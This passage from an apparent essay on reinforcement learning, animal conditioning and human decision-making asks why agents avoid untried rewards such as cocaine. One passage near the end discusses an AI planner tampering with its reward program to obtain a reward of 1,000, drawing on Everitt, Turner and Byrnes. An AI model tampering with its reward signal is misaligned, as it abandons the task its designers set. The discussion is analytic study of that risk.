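Experience with similar options can also set the estimated value of an untried one. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many actions, so an update for one action changes its estimates for others. For example, suppose a learner estimates the value of coffee by adding a number for "stimulant" to a number for "hot drink". Both start at 0, and coffee gives a reward of 3. The learner can't tell which feature produced the reward, so each number rises towards 1.5. Cocaine is also a stimulant, so its estimate approaches 1.5 too, although the learner has never taken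 it. When there is no coffee, this learner chooses cocaine over work. If coffee had made it ill, its estimate for cocaine would have been negative. Since most adults who have never used cocaine have used alcohol, nicotine or some other drug, few of them are likely to start from a neutral estimate.

Similar effects appear in language models. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts had all failed. The model was then trained with a method that does not give it the correct answers, and over the course of training it solved about 65% of these problems at least once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so eight failures do not show that success was out of reach. But the average success rate also climbed to about 49%, which luck would not easily explain. Learning from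 the answers it sampled had made the model more likely to answer these problems correctly, even though its first attempts at them had all failed.

Many animals have an innate version of the pessimistic start, a wariness of unfamiliar food called food neophobia. A rat typically eats a little of a new food and returns for more only if it stays well. This caution evolved, so the rat doesn't need an earlier bad meal to learn it. Rats can also associate a taste with illness that begins hours later, so they can learn to avoid a food even when its harm is delayed. Neophobia cannot explain much of people's refusal of cocaine, because it would apply equally to a harmless unfamiliar food and it fades as the new thing becomes familiar.

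Engineers build similar caution into offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs, and cannot try anything itself. It can only guess the value of an action missing from the record. Because the Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, it tends to select guesses that are too high. A learner that could act would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't, so designers subtract a penalty from its estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the record. If the learner estimates the drug's value at 3 and the penalty is 5, the adjusted estimate is −2 and the learner keeps working. Pessimistic Bayesian agents become similarly cautious through reasoning, because they plan for bad possibilities that they cannot rule out.

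Without a pessimistic starting estimate, a penalty or a bad experience with something similar, the learner abstains only because it has not learned to want the drug. Its value of 0 for the drug reflects a lack of experience, not a judgement that the drug is worthless. It therefore has no reason to avoid a first dose or, after taking one by accident, to resist the next. By contrast, a person who refuses cocaine because of what it does to people might well keep refusing after someone spiked their drink, and might even be more careful about parties.

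### A network that learns to infer rewards

Gwern Branwen argues, against Turner, that a model-free training method need not produce a model-free agent. Training might instead produce a network that works out where the reward is and pursues it, including reward it has not yet received.

Gwern's example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. A network without memory, trained with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the rewards are swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever indefinitely. If training resumes, it unlearns the habit only slowly. This network fits Turner's description, because it does not pursue reward even though reward shaped its behavior.

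A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. If it gets the same training with access to the rewards it has received, and the payoffs swap often enough during that training, it learns to detect swaps. When the payoffs swap again after training has stopped, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other one. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, are fixed by then, so the change comes entirely from what the network has kept in memory.

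Experiments in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) support the main point. The researchers trained recurrent networks with a model-free algorithm on long series of such problems, then froze the weights and tested the networks on new ones. In one series, the chances of reward on the two levers drifted during each episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network adapted faster when the chances changed quickly, and it did better than several standard algorithms, including one that used the same kind of update as the greedy worker. In the tasks where the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance dropped to chance.

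Another of their tasks comes closer to the case of an untried drug. There were eleven levers. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which lever gave 5. The position of the lever that gave 5 changed at random from episode to episode, and each episode lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the informative lever first, although it gave less than any of the others. It inferred from the result which lever gave 5 and pulled that one next, without having tried it in that episode. The expected total reward from this strategy was about 20.6 per episode, compared with 11 for searching the other levers one by one.

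Wang and colleagues also used a two-step task that psychologists designed to separate habit from planning. The first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one of the places gives a reward far more often. If a reward follows an unusual transition, a learner acting from habit repeats its first choice, while a planner switches to the choice that more reliably leads to the same place. The network's choices matched the planner's, although Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that networks trained in this way behave like ideal statistical reasoners on prediction and lever tasks, and that their internal computations have a similar structure.

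The AI researcher Rohin Shah considers the result unsurprising. In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he calls it basic reinforcement learning theory, since an agent that cannot see everything relevant has to act on what it has observed so far. That explains why such networks arise but does not weaken Gwern's objection. If we should expect them whenever training tasks vary and the agent can see how well it is doing, many capable agents may be like this.

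Reward had trained the networks in these experiments to make such inferences, because in earlier episodes the lever that the signal indicated had repeatedly given a reward of 5. However, rewards of this kind can train a general ability to find reward, which the learner may then apply to a source it has never used. Gwern adds that if the network had an input indicating which lever gave the reward, it would learn to use that too, and could change levers without a failed pull. An agent with this ability might respond to a description of the drug's reward by seeking out the drug, without first taking it by accident.

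## How a model can put a value on an outcome never sampled

Someone who considers taking cocaine and decides against it has predicted what would happen and judged how good or bad it would be. The prediction can come from books, friends and general knowledge. The judgement is harder to explain, because one of the outcomes is a feeling the person has never had.

### Two factors

A model-based chooser values an action a by adding up its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability:

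value of a = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × R(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome, and R(o) is the reward the chooser predicts from that outcome. Suppose the office worker, who has never eaten at the noodle bar, expects an 80% chance of getting a seat and a lunch worth 3, and a 20% chance of a wasted walk worth −1. The value of going is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. If a colleague mentions that the bar has added tables, the worker's estimate of the chance of a seat might rise to 95%, which would raise the value to 2.8.

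The colleague's remark changed the worker's world model, which supplies P, but the 3 did not come from that model. A world model can include everything cocaine does to the heart, the brain and a person's finances, and even the fact that the brain's reward signal would be very strong. These facts affect the sum only if the chooser's reward model turns them into a number for R.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes defines a model-based agent partly by its inability to query the real reward function about hypothetical cases, so it has to learn about rewards by receiving them. Value iteration, Turner's example, doesn't have this limitation because it starts with every payoff known. Brains seem to learn to predict what comes next and to predict reward at least partly separately. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) found distinct brain signals for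 errors in each kind of prediction.

### Learning a maze before there is any reward

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed that rats can learn P without being rewarded. One group found food at the end of a maze from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and kept making many errors. A third group found food only from day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12, according to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along and used it once they had a reason to. He called this latent learning.

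The greedy learner of the previous section could not have improved so suddenly. It would have learned nothing during the ten days without reward, and should then have improved as slowly as the first group. The rats may have had some reward in those ten days, since a rat might like being lifted out of a maze, but such a weak reward does not readily explain the sudden improvement.

However, the rats had eaten food all their lives, so they already had a value for it. Latent learning shows how an animal can combine a new P with an old R, but it doesn't show what happens when R is missing.

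### Rats that had to taste first

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues came closer to that question by changing an animal's bodily state. A drink is worth more to a thirsty rat than to one that isn't thirsty. They asked whether a rat could use this difference before it had tried the drink in both states.

In one early study, Dickinson and a colleague trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could not learn the rewards' new values during the test. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, but the rats preferred the action that had brought sugar water only if they had earlier consumed both rewards while thirsty.

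*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes a similar test in which only the level of thirst changed. For six days, 32 rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. Half of them tried a flavoured sweet or starchy solution on their thirsty days, and the other half tried it on the days with free access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of each group again got free access to water. During the 30-minute test, the lever delivered nothing.

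| State when first trying the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed the lever as much as they had in training. Among the sated rats, only those that had already tried the solution while sated pressed less. When the lever delivered the solution again, sated rats worked less for it than thirsty rats did, relative to their own rates in training, which shows that it was worth less to them.

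There were only eight rats in each row, and the statistical test compared the 40% group with the other three combined, so the individual percentages are rough. A second experiment strengthens the finding. Each of 36 rats tried one solution while thirsty and another while sated, and learned to get one with a lever and the other with a chain. When the rats were sated again, they cut back selectively on the action that had produced the solution they had tried while sated. Lower thirst alone, or the familiar surroundings, would have affected both actions equally.

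Dickinson called the process *incentive learning*. A rat has to consume an outcome in a given bodily state to learn how good it is in that state. Until then, its actions follow the old value. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues later repeated the result with hunger (*Motivational control after extended instrumental training*).

Dickinson had a similar experience, which Byrnes retells in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, because his plan still relied on the value the fruit had for him before he was sick. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

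### Rats that did not have to taste

A later experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) slid a metal lever through the wall of a rat's cage and played a sound shortly before squirting water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

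One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without any salt water. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever from its first appearance. They pressed it more than eleven times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

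Later that day the rats got the salt water again, and this time they licked their lips at it. But this pleasant experience did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become. Five days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the salt water in the meantime.

A model-free value cannot explain this, because the rats had experienced only unpleasant outcomes after that lever, so its stored value would have been negative. The rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste and then assigned that taste a new value.

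### Why a cue and an action gave different results

In both sets of experiments, the rats already knew a taste when they entered a new bodily state. Unlike Dickinson's rats, those in the salt study behaved as if they knew the taste's new value.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, trace the difference to what the animals had to do. In the salt study, the lever only signaled the salt water, which came whether the rat approached the lever or fled from it. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning. Dickinson's rats had to act to get their reward, which is called instrumental learning. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) had already made this distinction in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, where they held that a cue's influence can adjust to a new bodily state without experience, but the value behind a deliberate action adjusts only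 with experience.

Researchers had usually treated Pavlovian learning as model-free. Dayan and Berridge argue that it can be model-based as well. In simplified form, their account says that

value of a cue in bodily state m = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | cue) × r(o, m)

Here r depends on both the outcome and the state of the body, m. When m changes from "enough salt" to "too little", r(salty taste, m) changes from negative to positive. P stays the same, and the cue becomes attractive at once. A model-free learner has stored only a total from the old state and cannot convert it to fit the new one. For deliberate actions, Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rat may instead rely on its memory of how good the outcome was, so it would have to taste the outcome again before its choices could change.

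Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for how a brain computes r(o, m) for a state it has never been in. An existing model multiplies the old reward by a factor for the body's current state, but this describes the change without explaining it, and the brain would have to predict which outcome was coming to apply the right factor. Part of the answer is probably innate. Rats with their neocortex removed can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they need salt, so the calculation does not require the part of the brain most associated with reasoning. Salt deficiency can kill an animal, and one that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die before it did.

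Byrnes also attributes the salt result to inborn circuits, but he thinks timing may matter more than the distinction between cues and actions. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came as the lever withdrew. Dickinson's rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap. In his account, the inborn circuits respond to predictions of things like an imminent salty taste, and these predictions fade quickly when other steps come in between.

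An observation by Balleine supports Byrnes. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap, which was the last step before the food. Only the last step had adjusted to the rats' fullness, and it had done so without any new tasting. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats that became short of salt pressed a lever more, but they did so equally whether it had previously given them salt water or plain water. Byrnes suggests that the cage reminded them of salt and made them generally more eager, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. If so, even the salt-starved rats were not pressing the lever to get salt.

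Dayan and Berridge also discuss a rival explanation, in which Dickinson's rats did predict the new value of acting but were very unsure of it. Habit then controlled their behaviour until tasting the outcome removed the doubt. A Pavlovian prediction may be more certain because it doesn't depend on whether an action works. Dayan and Berridge leave open which explanation is right.

The case of cocaine is closer to Dickinson's experiments than to the salt study. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes salt as the only known food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Responses to cues for other foods also adjust quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release in rats that had eaten their fill, without any new pairing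 of cue and food. But laboratory rats have been full before, so they may have already learned what food is worth in that state. No known inborn rule assigns a value to cocaine, and taking it for the first time is a deliberate action, often several steps away from the effect. A person considering it is also worse placed to judge its value than any of these rats, which had all at least tasted the outcome.

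### How much of human choice is planning

People use models when they choose, though not exclusively. The best-known evidence comes from the two-step task, which Wang and colleagues later gave to their networks. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play 201 rounds. In each round, a person first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other character's pair 30% of the time. The person then chose from that pair and could win money, with chances of winning that drifted slowly during the game.

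As with the networks, a win after an unusual route distinguishes a habit learner, which repeats its first choice, from a planner, which switches. The players combined the two strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the route was usual. In the model that fitted best, a typical player gave 39% of the weight to planned values and 61% to model-free ones. The middle half of players gave planning between 29% and 59%. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected both kinds of value.

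Later work has made the split between model-based and model-free learning less clear. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked players of a similar game to rate an irrelevant feature they had seen around the time of a choice. The ratings changed with the rewards, as expected from model-free learning, but also depended on whether the player should have made that choice according to the player's model of the game. Planning apparently helped train the model-free values. If this happens outside the laboratory, thinking through the consequences of a drug might gradually make the thought of it less appealing. But the players were learning from money they had actually won, so the study does not show that imagined consequences alone can change these values.

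Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) raise a more serious challenge in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. When they gave players fuller instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the rules can look like a mix of planner and habit learner, and that many players do misunderstand them. The 39% figure is therefore better read as a result of one version of the task than as a fixed fact about people.

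In all these versions, players earned money or points, whose value they already knew. The task therefore tests whether people use P when they choose, but not how they find R for something new.

### Building a value from familiar parts

One can find R for something new by imagining it as a combination of familiar things. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013), in *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, asked people to consider unfamiliar foods made from familiar ones, such as a jelly made of tea. Brain scans suggested that people imagined such a food by activating separate memories of its ingredients at the same time, in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. The participants then put a value on these foods, which they had never eaten, by bidding in an auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what a food is worth to you. The bids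 measure what participants expected, but don't show whether they would have liked the foods.

This method works better for some of cocaine's effects than for others. Consider a person who has never taken the drug and who puts the chance of dependence at 20%, close to the lifetime figure for users. They imagine dependence as a loss of money, work and friends, and give it a value of −18. They are also sure that people close to them would disapprove, which they value at −1.5. The expected harm is

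0.2 × 18 + 1.5 = 5.1

The person imagines the high as something like a good party, worth 2. Their forecast for taking cocaine is 2 − 5.1 = −3.1, so they refuse. Suppose the high would really be worth 10 to them. With the same harms, the correct forecast is 10 − 5.1 = +4.9. By their own method, they should have accepted, but they refused because they underrated the reward.

The error is easy to make because the harms consist of familiar things. Most people have lost money, disappointed a parent or been ill, and can imagine more of the same, but they may have no similar experience to help them imagine the high. A reader named Vladimir_M made this point in reply to *Basics of Human Reinforcement* (Alexander, 2011), an essay that asks how people come to avoid things they have never tried. Someone who has never used heroin, the reader observed, can picture a homeless addict's misery but cannot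 get anything like the pleasure from a description. The reader also noted that smokers who say they can't quit will go without cigarettes for hours where smoking carries a fine, even if they have never paid one. Anyone can imagine a fine because it is a loss of money.

A refusal that depends on this error is easily reversed. In the example, the person refuses only if they value the high below 5.1. If they thought the high was equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, they would expect 6, and the forecast would be +0.9. A chance of about 39% that it was worth 10 would be enough to change their mind. If they valued the high at 10, they would refuse only if dependence were worse than −42.5.

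The value assigned to dependence could also be wrong. A person can imagine losing a job, but craving a drug for years may be as unfamiliar as the high, and leaving out the craving would make the harm look too small. This error could offset the underrated reward. Underrating the reward also can't fully explain abstinence, since many of the Vietnam veterans knew what heroin felt like and still stayed away from it at home.

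An artificial planner has the same problem with tampering. In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that has never tampered with its reward program could explain all its past rewards with either of two rules. Reward might be the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in the goal area, or it might be whatever number the program outputs. Suppose the agent now considers making the program output 1,000 while the goal area is empty, which it has never tried. It predicts a reward of 0 if it learned the rule about diamonds and rocks, and 1,000 if it learned the rule about the program's output. The planner in Turner's essay that seeks out cocaine from the start must have the second kind of reward model, but experience without tampering doesn't guarantee that a planner will learn it.

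Byrnes gives a reason to expect the agent to keep the first rule. Once an agent can predict its rewards from diamonds, little prediction error remains to train it to want the reward number itself. A child who learns to like sweets and later reads about the brain's reward signals does not automatically start to want the signals. Like Turner, Byrnes thinks an agent may still come to care somewhat about reward itself, but he expects this to be one desire among several.

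### Paul's argument that some values are out of reach

In the example, the person assigned the wrong value to the high. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that in some cases a person cannot assign any value to an outcome.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Her examples include tasting a durian for the first time and, for someone born deaf, hearing. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what the person cares about most. Having a child can be both, and so can becoming a vampire, the imaginary case that opens her book. Paul argues that choosing rationally in the usual way requires comparing the values of the possible outcomes, and that in many important choices, an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live through it. A person who cannot know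 what it would be like cannot assign that value, and so cannot make the comparison.

By this argument, a person who has never taken cocaine doesn't know R(high). Better statistics on dependence would not help, because they improve only the estimate of P. Paul allows that some unknown experiences, such as being eaten by a shark, are easy to rule out. But the high is both the unfamiliar part of taking cocaine and its attraction, so the person can't reject the drug on the grounds that everything about it is bad.

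Many philosophers have replied that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make this case in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). Someone who has never eaten durian can learn how many people enjoy it and whether those people otherwise have tastes similar to their own. Pettigrew shows how such evidence could enter the calculation in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015). He treats the unknown value as another uncertainty. The person lists the values the high might have, gives each a probability, and takes the weighted average, as in the calculation above that gave 2 and 10 equal chances.

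Paul objects that a person who decides whether to have a child by looking up the average satisfaction of parents has stopped consulting their own view of their future, and has no way to know whether they resemble the average parent. Better evidence could answer the second objection. The first is stronger when someone is choosing a way of life than when they are deciding about a drug, since few people would think it inauthentic to refuse cocaine because of how it had turned out for others.

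In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), Kind questions the premise that people can learn what an experience is like only by having it. She argues that people can imagine new experiences by altering and combining ones they have had, and that some are much better at this than others. The people who valued tea jelly did something similar. How far this method can go must depend on a person's past experiences. Someone who has taken a prescribed stimulant is better placed to imagine cocaine than someone who has never had anything stronger than tea. Even so, they could not tell how accurately they had imagined it without taking the drug.

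A person can also decide without considering how the drug would feel. A surgeon who is due to operate in the morning can refuse cocaine to protect the patient, and that reason applies whether the high is worth 2 or 10. Paul accepts that people can choose on such grounds. Her argument concerns choices that depend on what an experience would be like, and many refusals of cocaine may not depend on that.

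She proposes that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, whatever it turns out to be. This seems reasonable for parenthood. The proposal is weaker for cocaine, because the discovery may make it harder to stop, and because mere curiosity would be a reason to try every drug once.

Pettigrew's reply seems to be enough as an account of how to choose. A person with a rough range for R can complete the sum and see whether the answer depends on where in that range the true value lies. It is less clear that such a number motivates people as a remembered pleasure does. Alexander asks why, if he knows that heroin is extremely enjoyable, he can't become addicted just by thinking about it. He guesses that this kind of knowledge links an act to its consequences too weakly to provide much motivation. The rats that kept working for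 a drink they no longer needed suggest that something similar can happen even with an outcome the animal has tasted many times.

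## Learning from what others say and suffer

A description of a drug's dangers may motivate a person less than a remembered pleasure would, but people also learn from how others react. A boy who mentions cocaine at dinner and sees his father's face harden learns that his father thinks the drug is dangerous. The reaction is also unpleasant for the boy, so it can train him as any other unpleasant result of his actions would.

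### A fact or a punishment

Other people's experience can add a fact to a person's world model. Someone who hears that a neighbour lost his house through cocaine will consider that outcome more likely. The news affects their choices only because they already care about having a house.

Other people's reactions can also be rewards or punishments in themselves. Seeing someone frightened is unpleasant, and so is feeling ashamed in front of a parent. Suppose that each time the boy brings up cocaine, the reaction is worth −2 to him. With the greedy worker's update rule and a learning rate of 0.1, his value estimate for showing an interest in cocaine falls to −0.2 after one conversation and about −1.3 after ten. If his estimates for similar actions move together, as the estimates for coffee and cocaine did in the earlier example, taking cocaine also acquires a negative value, even though he has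 never taken it.

The boy's avoidance therefore comes partly from reward learning, as does a habit of refusing drugs learned through childhood praise. An artificial agent that had never received anything like his father's look would not have this aversion unless something else in its training had produced it.

A person can also refuse a drug because they predict disapproval, as the non-user in the previous section did by giving it a value of −1.5. On a trip abroad, where nobody at home could find out, someone who only predicts disapproval would lose that reason to refuse, while someone trained by past disapproval would still feel uneasy. The Vietnam veterans who gave the disapproval of friends and family as a reason for avoiding heroin could have been describing either a prediction or this trained unease.

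### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are afraid of snakes, but most reared in laboratories are not. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an early experiment by Susan Mineka and her colleagues in which six monkeys without this fear watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six became afraid of snakes too.

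A frightened parent might be teaching its offspring a fact or causing it distress. Later experiments by Mineka and Cook suggest that the distress matters. The more fear the filmed or live "model" monkey showed, the more the observers showed while they watched. In the first session, all the observers became distressed, including those that could not see the snake. In later sessions, only those that could see it still showed fear. Apparently the distress wore off quickly in the monkeys that could not see the snake, while the others had become afraid of the snake itself. A single session was enough to produce this fear.

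Learning fear by watching others also depends on the object. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, filmed two monkeys that were terrified of a live snake and a large toy snake. They then edited the film so that the same behaviour seemed to be a response to either small toy snakes or brightly coloured artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks, with about 17 minutes of film per session.

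Before and after the sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get food. The experimenters timed each reach, up to 60 seconds, and recorded 12 signs of disturbance, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. At first, both groups reached for the food quickly. After the films, the monkeys in the snake group took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and showed more disturbance. The monkeys in the flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before. A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, found the same pattern with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers.

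In another experiment, monkeys learned at similar speeds whether flowers or toy snakes signalled a reward, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about. In terms of the update rule, the punishment was the same for both objects, but the observers learned from it about snakes and hardly at all about flowers. They had never met a snake or a flower before, so Cook and Mineka think the difference is probably evolved.

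One of the two filmed monkeys had itself grown up in the laboratory and learned its fear by watching another monkey, so the fear had passed through at least two animals that no snake had ever harmed.

A bag of white powder is more like the flowers than the snake. Cook and Mineka point out that people rarely develop phobias of guns or electrical outlets, although these are at least as likely as snakes to be part of a frightening event. If people learned fear as selectively as the monkeys did, watching a user suffer would do little to make them afraid of cocaine itself.

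### Rats with sick companions

In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, Bennett Galef and his colleagues found no evidence that rats learn to avoid a food from a sick companion that has eaten it. This is surprising because rats learn to avoid a taste after one illness and can smell what a companion has just eaten. The researchers fed a "demonstrator" rat a new food and immediately injected the rat with lithium chloride, which made it ill. An observer rat then spent time with the sick demonstrator, and the researchers tested whether the observer avoided that food.

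Observer rats did not learn to avoid a food that a sick demonstrator had eaten, even though earlier studies had established both of the abilities they seemed to need. Observers could tell from a demonstrator which food it had eaten, and rats could learn to avoid a taste that was paired with the presence of a sick rat. In other work, Galef found that rats usually come to prefer a food they have smelled on a companion's breath, and the companion's illness apparently does not prevent this.

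People can reason about why someone is ill, so the result does not carry over to them directly. But what they see of cocaine can be similarly one-sided. Guests at a party see a user become cheerful and talkative within minutes, but they may never see the debts, or may put them down to something else. A person who learned only by watching might learn about all of the drug's benefits but only some of its harms, much like the learner in the earlier example whose punishment arrived fifty steps late.

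### Shocks felt, watched and described

People can learn to fear arbitrary objects by watching others, at least in the laboratory. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, about 90 people learned by watching someone else that one of two colours signalled a threat. They then rated that colour as more frightening than the other. The next day, what they had learned influenced their route through a grid of circles, where avoiding the threatening colour could take extra steps.

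*Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* reports another experiment, in which distress at watching a friend suffer was not enough to make observers fear the right signal. In each of 35 pairs of male friends aged 18 to 27, one friend watched the other receive electric shocks after one signal and never after a second. The shocked friend's reactions made every observer sweat, as measured by the electrical conductance of the skin. When the observers later saw the signals themselves, only those who had worked out which one came before the shocks reacted more strongly to it.

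Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps (2004) compared three ways of learning the same danger. Some participants received shocks along with a picture of a particular face, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told that the face meant a shock. The researchers then showed the faces, sometimes keeping them in view and sometimes using backward masking, in which a second image replaces the face so quickly that participants do not consciously see it.

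According to the review *Social modulation of decision-making*, everyone reacted to the threatening face when they could see it. When they could not, only the people who had felt the shocks or watched someone else receive them reacted. Learning by watching therefore resembled learning from direct experience, whereas learning from instructions seemed to require that people recognise the danger. This is compatible with the study of friends, because people may need to notice a connection to learn it but not to react to it later.

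Brain research also suggests that instructions do not affect every system that learns from punishment. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* reports that instructions altered learning signals in those two regions, but not in the amygdala, which is important for learning fear.

A person who has only heard about cocaine's dangers may therefore refuse it when they stop to think, but not recoil immediately at the sight of it. Someone who grew up with an addicted parent might have both reactions. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from laboratory experiments with mild, brief shocks, whereas addiction develops over years.

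### Advice that outlasts the evidence

Advice saves people from learning everything by trial and error. In a 2011 news release from Brown University, Michael Frank, a neuroscientist there, gave the example of a sign that warns of high voltage. He added that believing advice for too long can be foolish, for instance when someone keeps losing on a slot machine that another person recommended.

Frank had studied this problem with Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*. Participants repeatedly chose between symbols that gave rewards at different rates. The researchers had falsely told them that one symbol was the most, or the least, likely to give a reward. This advice continued to influence their choices even though their own results contradicted it.

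A later version suggests how strong the effect can be. In *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015) asked 30 children, 31 adolescents and 26 adults to help a hungry mouse find cheese behind coloured mouseholes, which came in three pairs. In one pair, one hole had cheese 70% of the time and the other 30%, but a hint on the screen recommended the worse hole. Everyone saw each pair 60 times and found out after each choice whether it was correct.

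All age groups followed the hint at first and gradually moved towards the better hole. In a final test without feedback, the researchers offered a choice between the recommended hole and another that had also paid off 30% of the time. Someone who had learned only from results would choose each equally often. Adults chose the recommended hole 81% of the time, children 61% and adolescents 54%. The children's and adolescents' choices did not differ significantly from an even split.

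Doll and colleagues explain such results as confirmation bias in learning. In the version of their model that Decker and colleagues used, a person who chooses the recommended option updates its value by

Q ← Q + b · α[r − Q] if the result is better than expected

Q ← Q + (α / b)[r − Q] if it is worse

where b is the strength of the bias and a b of 1 means no bias. Suppose the option pays 1 on 30% of tries and 0 on the rest. An unbiased learner's estimate settles around 0.3. If b is 2, good results count four times as much as bad ones, and the estimate settles where the average gains and losses cancel out:

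0.3 × 2 × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × Q / 2

This gives a Q of about 0.63, so an option that usually fails looks almost as good as one that pays off 70% of the time. The median b for adults was 3.3, which would eventually raise the estimate to 0.82. Taken literally, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the adults' gradual move to the better hole. But Decker and colleagues fitted the model to the final test, so it need not describe every choice in training.

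A rival explanation is that people learn the true values but still favour the recommended option when they choose. Doll and colleagues considered a brain circuit that would work this way, but their data fitted the learning bias better. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed the choices of 103 people. In the final test, the odds were nearly five to one that a participant would pick the falsely recommended symbol over an equally rewarded one. The best-fitting model added a fixed bonus to the recommended symbol's value at the moment of choice. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, a person would prefer another symbol only if its estimated value were more than 0.3 higher.

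The two explanations make different predictions about a person who has heard warnings about cocaine and then tries it. If warnings distort learning, the pleasure will raise the drug's value less than it would have without them. If warnings act as a penalty at the moment of choice, the person will learn the drug's full value but may still refuse a second dose, as long as the value stays below the penalty.

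Even if people learn without bias, their own experience is less likely to disprove a warning than a recommendation. Someone who follows a false recommendation keeps getting bad results that could expose it, while someone who heeds a warning never tries the option and so gets no results of their own that could contradict it. The warning works like the pessimistic starting value that protected the greedy learner, except that it comes from other people. This is also true of false warnings, so the fact that people keep avoiding something is no evidence that it is dangerous.

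Advice does not always outweigh experience, though. Viúdez, Keating and colleagues note that in three studies people neglected instructions once they had their own experience, while other research found the opposite. The hint about the mouseholes also came from a screen rather than a parent or a friend. Decker and colleagues suggest that young people's reliance on experience may help explain why anti-drug campaigns have had limited success. This reliance seems to better explain why a warning has less effect after a good first experience, because the children and adolescents in the study did follow the hint at first.

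### The fall in cocaine use after 1986

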